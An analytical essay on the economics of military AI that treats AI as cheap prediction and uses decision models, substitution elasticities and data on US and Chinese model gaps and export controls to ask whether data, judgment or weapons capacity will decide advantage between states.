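# Which military complements to cheap AI prediction will decide advantage between states

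## The question and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) largely to work out things they cannot observe directly. Software sorts satellite pictures and drone video, links intercepted radio signals to particular units, and estimates where a convoy will be in an hour. Economists call all of this "prediction", and its price has fallen steeply as computing power and algorithms have improved. If every major military can buy good prediction cheaply, it is unlikely to give any of them a lasting advantage. The advantage would then most likely come from the other things a military needs to make predictions useful.

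The obvious example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders had the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and proposes and manages targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

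Feldstein's complaint is partly about what "advantage" means. *The More Dismal Science*, by the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2024), points out that the highly advanced American military failed to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and that states with weak armies can have strong resolve. A state can therefore have a military advantage and still lose the war. Military advantage is the ability to get better results than a rival in the fighting itself, by finding and destroying more of what matters to the enemy or by protecting more of one's own.

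### One decision, step by step

A satellite image might show a long vehicle parked under a camouflage net on a desert road. The vehicle may be a mobile missile launcher or a water tanker. An officer has to decide whether to fire a missile at it before it drives off.

The image is data, and so are the thousands of earlier images from which the software learned to tell launchers from tankers. The next step is prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), three economists at the University of Toronto, define it in the statistical sense, as using existing data to fill in missing information. This includes working out what is under the net now as well as where the vehicle will be at dawn. The result is a probability, say 80 percent that the vehicle is a launcher and 20 percent that it is a tanker.

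The officer can't decide whether to fire from that number alone. "Prediction has no value in the absence of a decision," Agrawal and colleagues write, and a decision also needs judgment. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) describes judgment as the specification of payoffs, which means settling how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Suppose the officer's government holds that destroying a tanker and killing its driver is nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good. Firing is then worthwhile only above 90 percent confidence, so at 80 percent the officer waits. Now suppose that the launcher, if it is one, is about to fire on a city, and that destroying it is four times as good as hitting a tanker by mistake is bad. Firing is then worthwhile above 20 percent, so the officer fires. The image and the 80 percent estimate are the same in both cases, but the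 payoffs differ, and more imagery would not have supplied them.

Commanders can sometimes do this weighing in advance. If they can write down a rule (fire on any vehicle in this zone above 90 percent, provided no building stands within 300 metres), one judgment covers thousands of images and a machine can run the whole sequence. Often they cannot, because the vehicle is beside a clinic or ceasefire talks opened that morning, and someone has to judge each case as it comes. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect rules written beforehand to concentrate decisions at the top, and case-by-case judgment to push them down to junior ranks. They also sort military tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgment is.

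Prediction and judgment are harder to separate in a command post than in theory. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI system highlighting a single building on a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures, while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The highlight is formally a prediction, but in practice it determines which of the many buildings anyone will consider, which is a good part of the judgment.

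Action is the last step, in which the military fires the missile and hits the vehicle. A military's capacity to act includes the missile, the aircraft or ship that carries it, the crews who load it, and the factory that must replace it. The strike also produces new data, since the next satellite pass will show whether the wrecked vehicle was a launcher or a tanker.

Officers know this sequence as the OODA loop, short for "observe, orient, decide, act". John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, developed it in the early 1970s to explain how an agile fighter can beat a stronger one. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare the two schemes.

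| Step in the economics | Step in the OODA loop | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Observe | The satellite image, and earlier images of launchers and tankers |
| Prediction | Orient | An 80 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher |
| Judgment | Decide | How bad a mistaken strike would be compared with a missed launcher, and so whether to fire |
| Action | Act | The missile, and everything needed to deliver it |

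The match is loose. In a real headquarters, as they acknowledge, the phases run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them. It still helps distinguish kinds of work that one officer may do in the same few seconds.

By Goldfarb and Lindsay's account, machines have entered the observe-orient-decide-act loop one step at a time. Industrial armies mechanised action with engines that moved troops and guns that fired from a distance. Digital sensors and networks then automated much of the observing, and AI is now taking over part of the orienting. Each change moved the strain elsewhere. Musket volleys and area bombing made up for poor aim with mass, which took enormous forces. Guided weapons allowed smaller forces but needed far more elaborate command, because somebody had to know where each weapon should go. Better sensors then gave analysts more material than they could handle, which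 is why militaries turned to AI. If the pattern holds, the strain should move next to deciding, but this extrapolates from three episodes and the fourth may go differently.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if one becomes more valuable when the other gets cheaper or better. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, so one loses value when the other gets cheaper. In photography, cheaper computer arithmetic raised demand for its complements, the hardware and software in digital cameras, and cut demand for the chemicals used in film, which it replaced.

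In the desert example, the software is a substitute for the analyst's skill at telling launchers from tankers by eye. Missiles are a complement, because an army that identifies ten times as many launchers can use more missiles. The officer's judgment is also a complement, at least where nobody can write the rule beforehand, because the officer has to weigh each vehicle the software flags. If the analyst and the officer are the same person, that person's skill at identifying vehicles loses value while their judgment gains it.

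Whether AI complements or replaces people depends on the task. In *Comment on Scharre*, a response to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the economist Gross divides military uses into two kinds. In the first, machines take over routine work such as identifying targets, freeing skilled people for unusual cases. In the second, machines replace people in complex work, such as coordinating huge numbers of expendable drones.

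### Where the idea came from

The argument began in business economics. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) argued in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, a Harvard Business Review article, that machine intelligence is in essence a prediction technology and that its main economic effect would be to lower the price of prediction. They expected people to start treating new problems as prediction problems, as engineers had done with driving when they stopped writing rules for every situation and trained software to predict what a human driver would do. They also expected the value of whatever goes together with prediction to rise, above all human judgment.

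The three economists expanded this into a book, *Prediction Machines* (2018), written mainly for managers. They expected demand for "reward function engineers", people who understand both what an organisation wants and what its machines can do. Steven Fino, a US Air Force officer and one of the book's early military readers, reviewed it for The Strategy Bridge in *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*. He thought operational planners would fill that role in the armed forces.

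*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) showed that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others. In the formal model in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment is not too difficult. That condition matters a good deal in war, where judgment is often very difficult.

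Goldfarb then applied the idea to military affairs with Lindsay. Their 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, observes that firms succeed with AI where they have plentiful data and clear goals, and that war tends to offer neither. They concluded that militaries using AI would need more human judgment, and would need it further down the ranks. An intelligent enemy would respond by attacking that judgment, through disinformation or by presenting targets that are morally hard to strike. They expected AI-enabled wars to drag on. The longer version, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), appeared in the Winter 2021/22 issue of the journal International Security. It identifies data and judgment as the two complements that cheap prediction makes more valuable, and concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

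Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that organisations that rebuild their data systems and decision-making around AI may gain an advantage, while merely replacing people with machines "will not provide a major advantage". Lindsay and Goldfarb based their forecasts on commercial experience and earlier waves of military automation. Some writers have since found the same pattern in the Iran war. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), for example, holds that AI has changed how human judgment works in targeting but has not replaced it.

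### The rival view

Many people who plan and pay for armed forces think otherwise. They expect AI to take over the work of soldiers and staff officers, so that the state with the best AI wins. Vladimir Putin put the popular version in 2017, when he said that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Lindsay calls a more careful version the "input theory", which holds that better data, computing power and algorithms improve military performance, and that the nation that harnesses them best gains a major edge over other great powers. Much of the argument depends on speed. If one side can see, interpret, choose and fire before the other has finished interpreting, the slower side may never get to use its wiser officers and larger stocks of ammunition. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) made this argument official American policy on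 9 January. The Secretary of War told the armed forces that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and ordered that the newest models reach them within 30 days of public release. He added that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

Even this memorandum allows for complements. It lists operational data from two decades of combat among American strengths and claims that no other military can replicate it. It also orders every part of the department to open its data to developers, on the ground that the advantage is otherwise "meaningless". The main disagreement is over judgment. The strongest form of the rival view holds that AI will come to judge as well as it predicts, in which case every state will be able to buy judgment too.

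### Three candidates and three tests

The four steps leave three candidates once prediction is cheap. The first is data, because the state with the best information about its enemies and its own past operations gets better predictions from the same software. The second is judgment, meaning an organisation's ability to decide what it wants, what it will not do and which errors it can tolerate, and to get those decisions in time to the people and machines that need them. The third is capacity to act, which gives a state an advantage if it can hit more of the targets that every state can now find. Goldfarb and Lindsay emphasise the first two. The third follows from the same logic, since finding a launcher is little use to an army that has run out of missiles.

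Scharre's own list, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is different: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. It leaves out weapons and factories because it covers what a state needs to have good AI, not what it needs after that. *Introduction*, by Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, lists among its open questions how extra investment in each of the four turns into military effectiveness.

An input must pass three tests to decide advantage between states. Being a complement to AI prediction is not enough, because a complement can gain value without giving any state an advantage. Butter, for example, gains value when bread gets cheaper, but a baker gains nothing over competitors by stocking it if every shop does.

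The complement must be scarce, meaning that more of it would improve results. Whether it is scarce depends on the rest of the chain. An army that finds fifty launchers a week and has five thousand missiles is not short of missiles. If it starts finding a thousand a week, it will run short within about five weeks, and missiles will become the binding constraint, the one input that limits the rest of the chain.

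Some states must also have more of the complement than others. If every military is equally short of experienced targeting officers, the shortage slows them all down but gives none an advantage.

To decide advantage, a complement must also be hard to copy within the time that matters. London taxi drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, which took two to four years of study, and this knowledge kept competitors out. Route-finding apps then gave it to anyone with a smartphone. Agrawal and colleagues observe that the drivers were as skilled as before, but their advantage had seriously eroded.

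Gross traces this idea to the "resource-based view" of business strategy, in which firms owe their success chiefly to their own resources and capabilities. He adds that owning the resources may not be enough, because they have to work together, and that gaps can close fast. Germany led in military technology when the Second World War began, but the United States led by the end because it already had the scientists and industrial capacity to mobilise. How hard an input is to copy depends on what the rival can mobilise and on how long the contest lasts, so a stockpile that no enemy could match in a six-week war may give little protection over ten years of rivalry.

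## How cheaper prediction shifts value to other inputs

Cheaper prediction can make missiles or good commanders more valuable, depending on how it combines with them. Simple arithmetic shows how this works, first for one decision and then for whole armies.

### When to fire

The officer watching the camouflaged vehicle needs three numbers. Let p be the probability that it is a missile launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher, and C the cost of destroying a water tanker by mistake. Waiting counts as zero. Firing is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

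p·B > (1 − p)·C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C)

If B is 1 and C is 9, the threshold is 9/10, the same 90 percent as before. If C is 19, the threshold rises to 19/20, or 95 percent. Two armies with these different values of C could buy the same software, run it on the same satellite image and get the same estimate of 92 percent, and the first would fire while the second waited. Neither would have made a mistake, because the software supplies only p and each government has to set B and C itself.

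Better prediction shrinks this disagreement. At 92 percent, a government holds fire if it thinks a mistaken strike is more than 11.5 times as bad as a successful one is good. At 99 percent, it holds fire only if it puts that ratio above 99. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about credit cards. A bank approves a payment it is sure is honest and refuses one it is sure is fraudulent. Only an unsure bank needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer or paying a thief. Near-perfect prediction would therefore replace the part of judgment that weighs errors, but governments would still have to judge whether destroying launchers is a good idea.

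### Why prediction alone can be worth nothing

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* models a decision-maker who does not know at the start which actions are good in which circumstances and has to work it out.

A military version might go like this. A vehicle on a screen is equally likely to be a launcher or a command truck. Holding fire is worth 6, whatever the vehicle turns out to be. Firing is worth 10 if it serves the government's aims and 0 if it harms them, and at first nobody knows which it would do. Destroying a launcher might wreck ceasefire talks. The truck might be carrying the one general who is willing to negotiate. Until somebody thinks it through, firing has an even chance of being right in each case. (In the paper's notation, holding fire pays S, firing pays R or r, and v is the chance that it pays R.)

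| Average result | Vehicle unidentified | Software identifies it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has worked out when firing is right | 6 | 6 |
| The officer has worked it out for both vehicles | 7 | 8 |

An officer without judgment holds fire and gets 6, because firing is worth 5 on average. Perfect prediction does not help this officer, who may learn that the vehicle is a launcher but still does not know whether to hit launchers. An officer with judgment but no prediction fires only if firing is right for both vehicles, which happens a quarter of the time, and averages 7. An officer with both fires whenever it is right for the vehicle that is there, which is half the time, and averages 8. Prediction is therefore worth 1 to an officer with judgment, and it doubles how often that officer fires.

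The table treats judgment as free, but in the model it takes time. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that one period of thought settles the matter, and δ (delta) the share of the payoff that survives each period of delay. On average, the share left by the time the officer has an answer is

q = λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, q is 0.91. If the vehicle is about to drive off, δ might be only 0.5, and the same officer's q drops to 0.67.

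With the payoffs above, perfect prediction is worth nothing when q is below 0.75, because the officer would lose so much by thinking that it is better to hold fire at once, even knowing what the vehicle is. Above 0.75, the value of prediction rises to a peak of about 1.17 when q is 0.94. It then falls towards 1, because an officer who judges that quickly can work out the right answer for both vehicles and has less need to know which one is there.

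At the bottom of that range, judgment is too difficult for prediction to complement it. The formal result of Agrawal and colleagues also sets a limit at the top, where judgment is so easy that the two become substitutes, but few wartime decisions are that easy. The bottom is the more likely danger for an army, which could buy excellent identification software and gain nothing from it because its officers cannot decide in time what they want. One way to avoid this is to write rules before the battle, so that officers do the slow thinking when delay does less harm.

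### A chain of steps

Prediction needs other inputs besides judgment, and any step between finding a target and hitting it can limit how many strikes an army makes. If in one day its software finds 1,000 targets, analysts check 400, commanders approve 300, and units have 100 weapons to fire, the army makes 100 strikes. Finding 10,000 targets instead would not increase the number of strikes. Tripling the weapons would raise it to 300, but more weapons beyond that would add nothing until commanders approved more targets.

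An improvement at one step may therefore show no result until another step improves too. Suppose the same army now has 1,000 weapons, so that approvals limit it to 300 strikes. If it automates checking alone, it still makes 300. If it automates approval alone, it makes 400. If it automates both, it makes 1,000. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can hand consecutive steps to AI, and also finds that productivity does not rise in proportion to improvements in AI. An army that has seen little benefit from targeting software might be close to a large benefit, or might lack something that software cannot provide.

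The step with the least capacity is also the best one for an enemy to attack. In the original chain, the army could lose half of the targets its software finds and still make 100 strikes, because the remaining 500 are more than its analysts can check. If it lost half its weapons, it would make only 50 strikes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point about economies, where damage to one link can be very costly when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

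Better prediction can also make each weapon achieve more, even if the number of strikes stays the same. If 60 of the 100 weapons destroy a real target and better identification raises that to 90, the army destroys 50% more targets with the same stock. Prediction can also help it choose targets. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are worth five times as much as each of the others. A hundred strikes picked at random would hit about ten of the valuable ones, for a total value of 140, counting each ordinary target as 1. Software that put the valuable targets first would raise the total to 500.

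These gains are large but limited. Once every weapon destroys one of the most valuable targets, better prediction can't increase the gains further. Someone still has to decide which targets are worth five times as much as the others.

### How easily one input replaces another

The army in the example can replace some of its missiles with information, but not all of them. Economists describe how far such replacement can go with the elasticity of substitution. A standard formula that contains it is

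Y = [½P^ρ + ½A^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, here the military effect an army achieves. P is the amount of prediction it can use, and A is the amount of everything else, such as weapons. The coefficients of one half give P and A equal weight. The parameter ρ (rho), which must be below 1, sets how well one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same relation to technology and human skill, and uses ρ = −1, so σ = ½, to represent strong complementarity. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls towards zero and the formula becomes the chain, where the scarcer input alone sets the result.

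The table compares ρ = −1 with ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2), starting from A = 1 in both cases. The "gain" columns give the increase in output if the army doubles A.

| Prediction (P) | Output, σ = ½ | Gain from doubling A | Output, σ = 2 | Gain from doubling A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 | 46% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 83% | 4.33 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 98% | 30.25 | 8% |
| Without limit | 2.00 | 100% | Without limit | 0% |

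When σ, the elasticity of substitution between prediction and weapons, is one half, ten times as much prediction raises output by 82 percent, and no amount of prediction can more than double it. Cheap prediction shifts value to weapons because extra weapons add more to output as prediction grows, until doubling them nearly doubles output.

When σ is 2, more prediction can raise output without limit. Extra weapons also add more output as prediction grows (0.91 at P = 10, against 0.46 at P = 1), but their contribution is a shrinking share of the total. The scarce input caps output only when σ is below 1.

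This is the best case for the rival view, in which the state with the best AI wins. If one army has a P of 10, another has a P of 20, and both have an A of 1, the army with better AI achieves 73 percent more when σ is 2 but only about 5 percent more when σ is one half. Even with σ at one half, a lead is worth more while prediction is still scarce. An army with a P of 2 achieves a third more than one with a P of 1. So a state that gets AI early could have an advantage that later fades even if its rival never catches up, because both have reached the point where better prediction adds little.

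### What the elasticity might be

The disagreement over σ extends well beyond military affairs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's enormous ones largely to economists' belief in production bottlenecks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution well below 1. They call the tasks "weak links" because total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They assume this low elasticity but discuss supporting evidence, including Young's (2025) estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving at their historical rates but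 had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The exact figure deserves some caution because they dated the automation of each task using queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

If armies resemble firms in this respect, further improvements in target-finding will soon bring little gain, and the large gains will come from automating more steps. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no longer σ once firms can change which tasks they automate. Given time, machines can replace more labour. The relevant elasticity may therefore be a good deal lower in a six-week war than over twenty years.

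They forecast growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of the past. If it instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, they forecast that incomes become infinite in about 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links.

Producing better AI may have bottlenecks of its own. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the feedback from using AI to improve AI could slow if human researchers, computing power or data fell short and other inputs could not make up for the shortage. A state that relied entirely on better prediction might therefore find it hard to improve.

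Military economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between soldiers and equipment from how armed forces respond to pay. If equipment can easily replace soldiers, forces should employ fewer soldiers for each pound they spend when soldiers get more expensive. Ridge and Smith, using British figures for 1953 to 1987, put the elasticity at around 1. Smith and colleagues got about 0.6 from a comparison of countries in 1976. *Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (MacDonald, 2006) used a series for British military wages, which both earlier studies lacked, and concluded that the elasticity was "some small positive number", much lower than their estimates. MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Economics of Military Outsourcing* (2010), extended the data from 2000 to 2006 and still found no detectable effect of wages on the demand for soldiers.

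That suggests strong complementarity, but the evidence is thin. MacDonald's first estimates rest on 29 yearly observations. He used spending in place of "defence", which nobody can measure directly, and assumed that the forces keep their costs as low as possible, which he himself doubted. Some of his statistical checks also indicated that the equation was missing something. Estimates of a related elasticity, between military and civilian staff, differ widely. His thesis puts it close to zero, whereas *Labour substitution and the scope for military outsourcing*, using British data for 1970 to 2008, puts it at around 0.75 and cannot rule out 1.

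Estimates of the elasticity are higher over longer periods. Between 1816 and 2007, states that grew richer shifted from soldiers towards equipment, to a degree that fits an elasticity of 1.15 to 1.24. One would expect this if armies can replace few soldiers with equipment in the short run but more after decades of reorganizing.

None of these figures is an elasticity between prediction and weapons. Hildebrandt (1999), in *The military production function*, describes ways to estimate one. Analysts can fit a curve to wartime records, as he did for the Vietnam War, or run a large military simulation and summarise how its results change with its inputs, as he did for maintenance crews and aircraft sorties. Until somebody does this for targeting software, the best guide is probably the physical limit in the chain example. For an army short of ammunition, σ is very likely below 1 during a war,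 because software can improve a missile's aim but cannot replace the missile. The case for a σ below 1 is weaker for judgment, because better software might do more of the judging itself.

### Two states with the same AI

Advantage is relative, so the formula needs a second army. In economic models of conflict, a common way to settle a contest is to give each side a share equal to its own output divided by the total:

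State 1's share = Y₁/(Y₁ + Y₂)

State 1 has twice as much of everything other than prediction, so A₁ is 2 and A₂ is 1. Both states have the same AI.

| Prediction available to both | State 1's share, σ = ½ | State 1's share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 100 | 66% | 52% |
| Without limit | 67% | 50% |

If σ is one half, cheap prediction helps the state that was already ahead in the complement, even though both sides get the same AI. Its share of total output rises from 57 to 67 percent. When prediction is abundant, each army's output depends only on its A, so State 1 ends up with 2/(2 + 1) of the total. State 1 gains because it previously had too few good targets to make full use of its extra missiles. If σ is 2, equal access moves the contest towards an even split, because abundant prediction outweighs the difference in weapons.

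If State 2 now has ten times as much prediction as State 1, 100 against 10, State 1 still takes 63 percent when σ is one half, but only 15 percent when σ is 2. The only difference between the two cases is σ, which nobody has measured. The result with σ at one half also depends on State 1 having reasonably good AI. If State 1 has a P of only 1 and State 2 has 10, State 1's share falls to 42 percent despite its weapons.

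The contest measures each side's share of the fighting, which is not its share of the political result. It also leaves out that a state that saw the table would build more of whatever it lacked, and that the enemy can lower P. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they model a single decision-maker, with no opponent trying to spoil the prediction, as there always is in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI gets good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, for instance by moving launchers only among real tankers. An army's P therefore depends partly on its enemy, while its stock of missiles mostly does not, though the enemy can try to destroy the missiles too.

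### Which tasks fall on which side

Using a single σ for a whole army is a simplification. Payroll and grand strategy both involve prediction, but software can take over nearly all of payroll and very little of grand strategy. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks into four categories by data and by difficulty of judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment easy to define | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting errors |
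| Judgment difficult | People and machines work together. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

Logistics suits AI because peacetime bureaucracy has already organized the work and kept records of it, and because everyone agrees that supplies should arrive on time and cheaply. Gross describes an AI tool from the 1980s that American forces used in the Gulf War to plan routes for supplies and personnel. By one account, it saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in the previous 30 years.

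Targeting errors arise when the goal is clear but the data are poor. In the firing rule, the commander has set B and C, but the software's estimate of p is wrong. Software that reports 95 percent when the true probability is 60 percent will pass a 90 percent threshold every time, and an automatic weapon will keep firing at civilians or its own side until someone notices.

Intelligence has the reverse problem. It has plenty of data from sensors and reports, but the mission changes, older data stop being relevant, and no one can write a rule for noticing when that happens. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can still complement human work here if people put a lot of effort into guiding and checking it. Strategy and command have neither good data nor settled goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI is of little use in defining a mission or its limits, and that it cannot take over giving soldiers a common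 purpose.

The model of Agrawal and colleagues suggests a slightly different pattern, in which cheaper prediction first raises the demand for judgment and may later lower it. An army might face 100 kinds of situation, ranked from most to least common. For the first 50, people know the right answer and can program it. AI can recognise the next 20, but an officer has to judge each one as it comes up. AI cannot tell the last 30 apart, so the army falls back on a default, such as holding fire. If better AI learns to recognise another 20, officers have 40 kinds of situation to judge, twice as many as before. If their staff then study those decisions and turn half of them into rules, the number falls back to 20.

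On this map, even the rarest and most confusing situations can be automated, because a machine can follow a default as easily as a person can. Goldfarb and Lindsay would leave these situations to people, which looks better suited to war. A bank can refuse a payment by default and correct a mistake the next day, but an army that holds fire by default may not get the chance to correct one if the vehicle it spared is a launcher aimed at a city.

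Armies can also make more tasks suitable for AI by collecting more data, standardising their procedures and writing more rules. Lindsay (2023) expects them to do so, and expects military AI to be used mostly in orderly, rule-bound settings. He also thinks this will cause unintended harms, including unmanageable administrative complexity and, in long, limited conflicts, human suffering that goes largely unnoticed.

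## Whether rival states get AI prediction of similar quality

A few countries and companies control the supply of AI that armies depend on, so rival armies may not have identical AI. If that supply is uneven enough, or easy enough to cut off, prediction itself could still help decide which states are stronger.

### What it takes to supply prediction

An army that wants software to tell launchers from tankers needs a trained model and the specialised chips, called accelerators, that run it. It also needs a data centre with enough electricity and cooling water, and engineers to connect the results to its maps and radios. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, stress that these inputs take different amounts of time to build. A country can buy accelerators for years and then find that it has too little electricity or water to use them. They compare AI with air power, where a country that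 buys foreign fighters but can't build any always depends on its supplier. Their model has no numbers yet, so it helps locate possible shortages but not measure them.

Scharre divides the supply of AI prediction into four inputs, which he calls battlegrounds. Data, like coal or oil, have to be collected and refined. Computing power, or "compute", gives leverage to whoever controls the supply chain for advanced chips. Talent means researchers and the companies that attract them. Institutions, which may matter most, are the organisations that use AI in the economy and the armed forces.

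Gross agrees that each of the four is essential but doubts that all of them carry over to military AI. Data gathered for one purpose often don't help with another, and the newest models need the newest chips, so China's huge population and industrial base may not produce good military AI. Large armed forces also struggle to make the four work together. He cites the US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater, which both tried to build many connected systems at once and failed because of the complexity. The Pentagon has more staff than any organisation except India's defence ministry, and decades as the dominant power gave it little reason to change. China could therefore match American models and still get more or less out of them than the United States does.

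### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies make the strongest models and mostly keep the weights, the trained parameters, to themselves. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best Chinese open-weight model is therefore roughly the minimum quality available to any state with enough chips.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*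 reported that Mozilla also estimated a four-month lag.

Other estimates sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (박, 2026).

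A small percentage gap in scores can amount to several months of progress. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, only about 5 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is also 8 points ahead of GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than eight months earlier. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four to eight months is probably the best summary of the gap for most of 2026. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so the gap would be wider if the Pentagon had access to a better one.

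The gap also depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), published in July, includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. That difference would have mattered a great deal to a state that planned to fight with hacking tools. The difference may not have lasted long, since by October a DeepSeek model had come second in another ranking of cybersecurity ability.

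### How well export controls have worked

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies are short of computing power. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, demand overwhelmed its capacity, and it stopped taking new subscribers three days later (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). This shortage matters to an army because even running a model takes a lot of computing power. Two states running the same model get equally good predictions for each image, but the one with ten times the chips can search ten times as many images.

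The controls have done less to hold down the quality of Chinese models. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. (Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.)

Chinese developers partly made up the difference by distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American models. Chinese companies also rented advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls did not prevent.

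In the autumn, it became harder for Chinese companies to use overseas computing power and to distil US models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a Commerce Department licensing rule, which took effect on 19 November, meant to keep Chinese companies from large amounts of overseas computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. People familiar with the matter said the new safeguards against distillation had delayed it, and that the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

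A longer interval between releases increases the average lag because a model falls further behind every month until its replacement arrives. If a laboratory releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind on the day of release, its lag climbs to ten months and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, the lag climbs to 16 and averages ten. China has several laboratories releasing at different times, so the national gap would grow less than that. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months for the national gap.

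These forecasts rest largely on anonymous accounts from the first week of the rule. There is also some evidence that China is adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Gross asks whether export controls push rivals to catch up through their own research, and GLM-5.4 is consistent with this. So far the controls seem to have delayed China by months, and it is too early to say whether the November rule will delay it further.

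### When a few months matter

A general AI index covers many kinds of task, most of which have little to do with finding launchers. For that job, a lower false alarm rate may be worth more than a newer model. If an army's software checks 100 launchers and 10,000 other large vehicles in a region, each percentage point cut from the false alarm rate means 100 fewer vehicles wrongly flagged as launchers.

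| Launchers found | Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 1 in 100 (100 vehicles) | 49% |
| 99 of 100 | 1 in 100 (100 vehicles) | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 1 in 1,000 (10 vehicles) | 90% |

Detecting nearly every launcher hardly changes how far an officer can trust a flag, because the false alarms come from the far more numerous tankers and lorries. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers from about half to 90 percent. The most likely way to do that is to collect more labelled pictures of local vehicles, and a model released eight months later won't have been trained on those.

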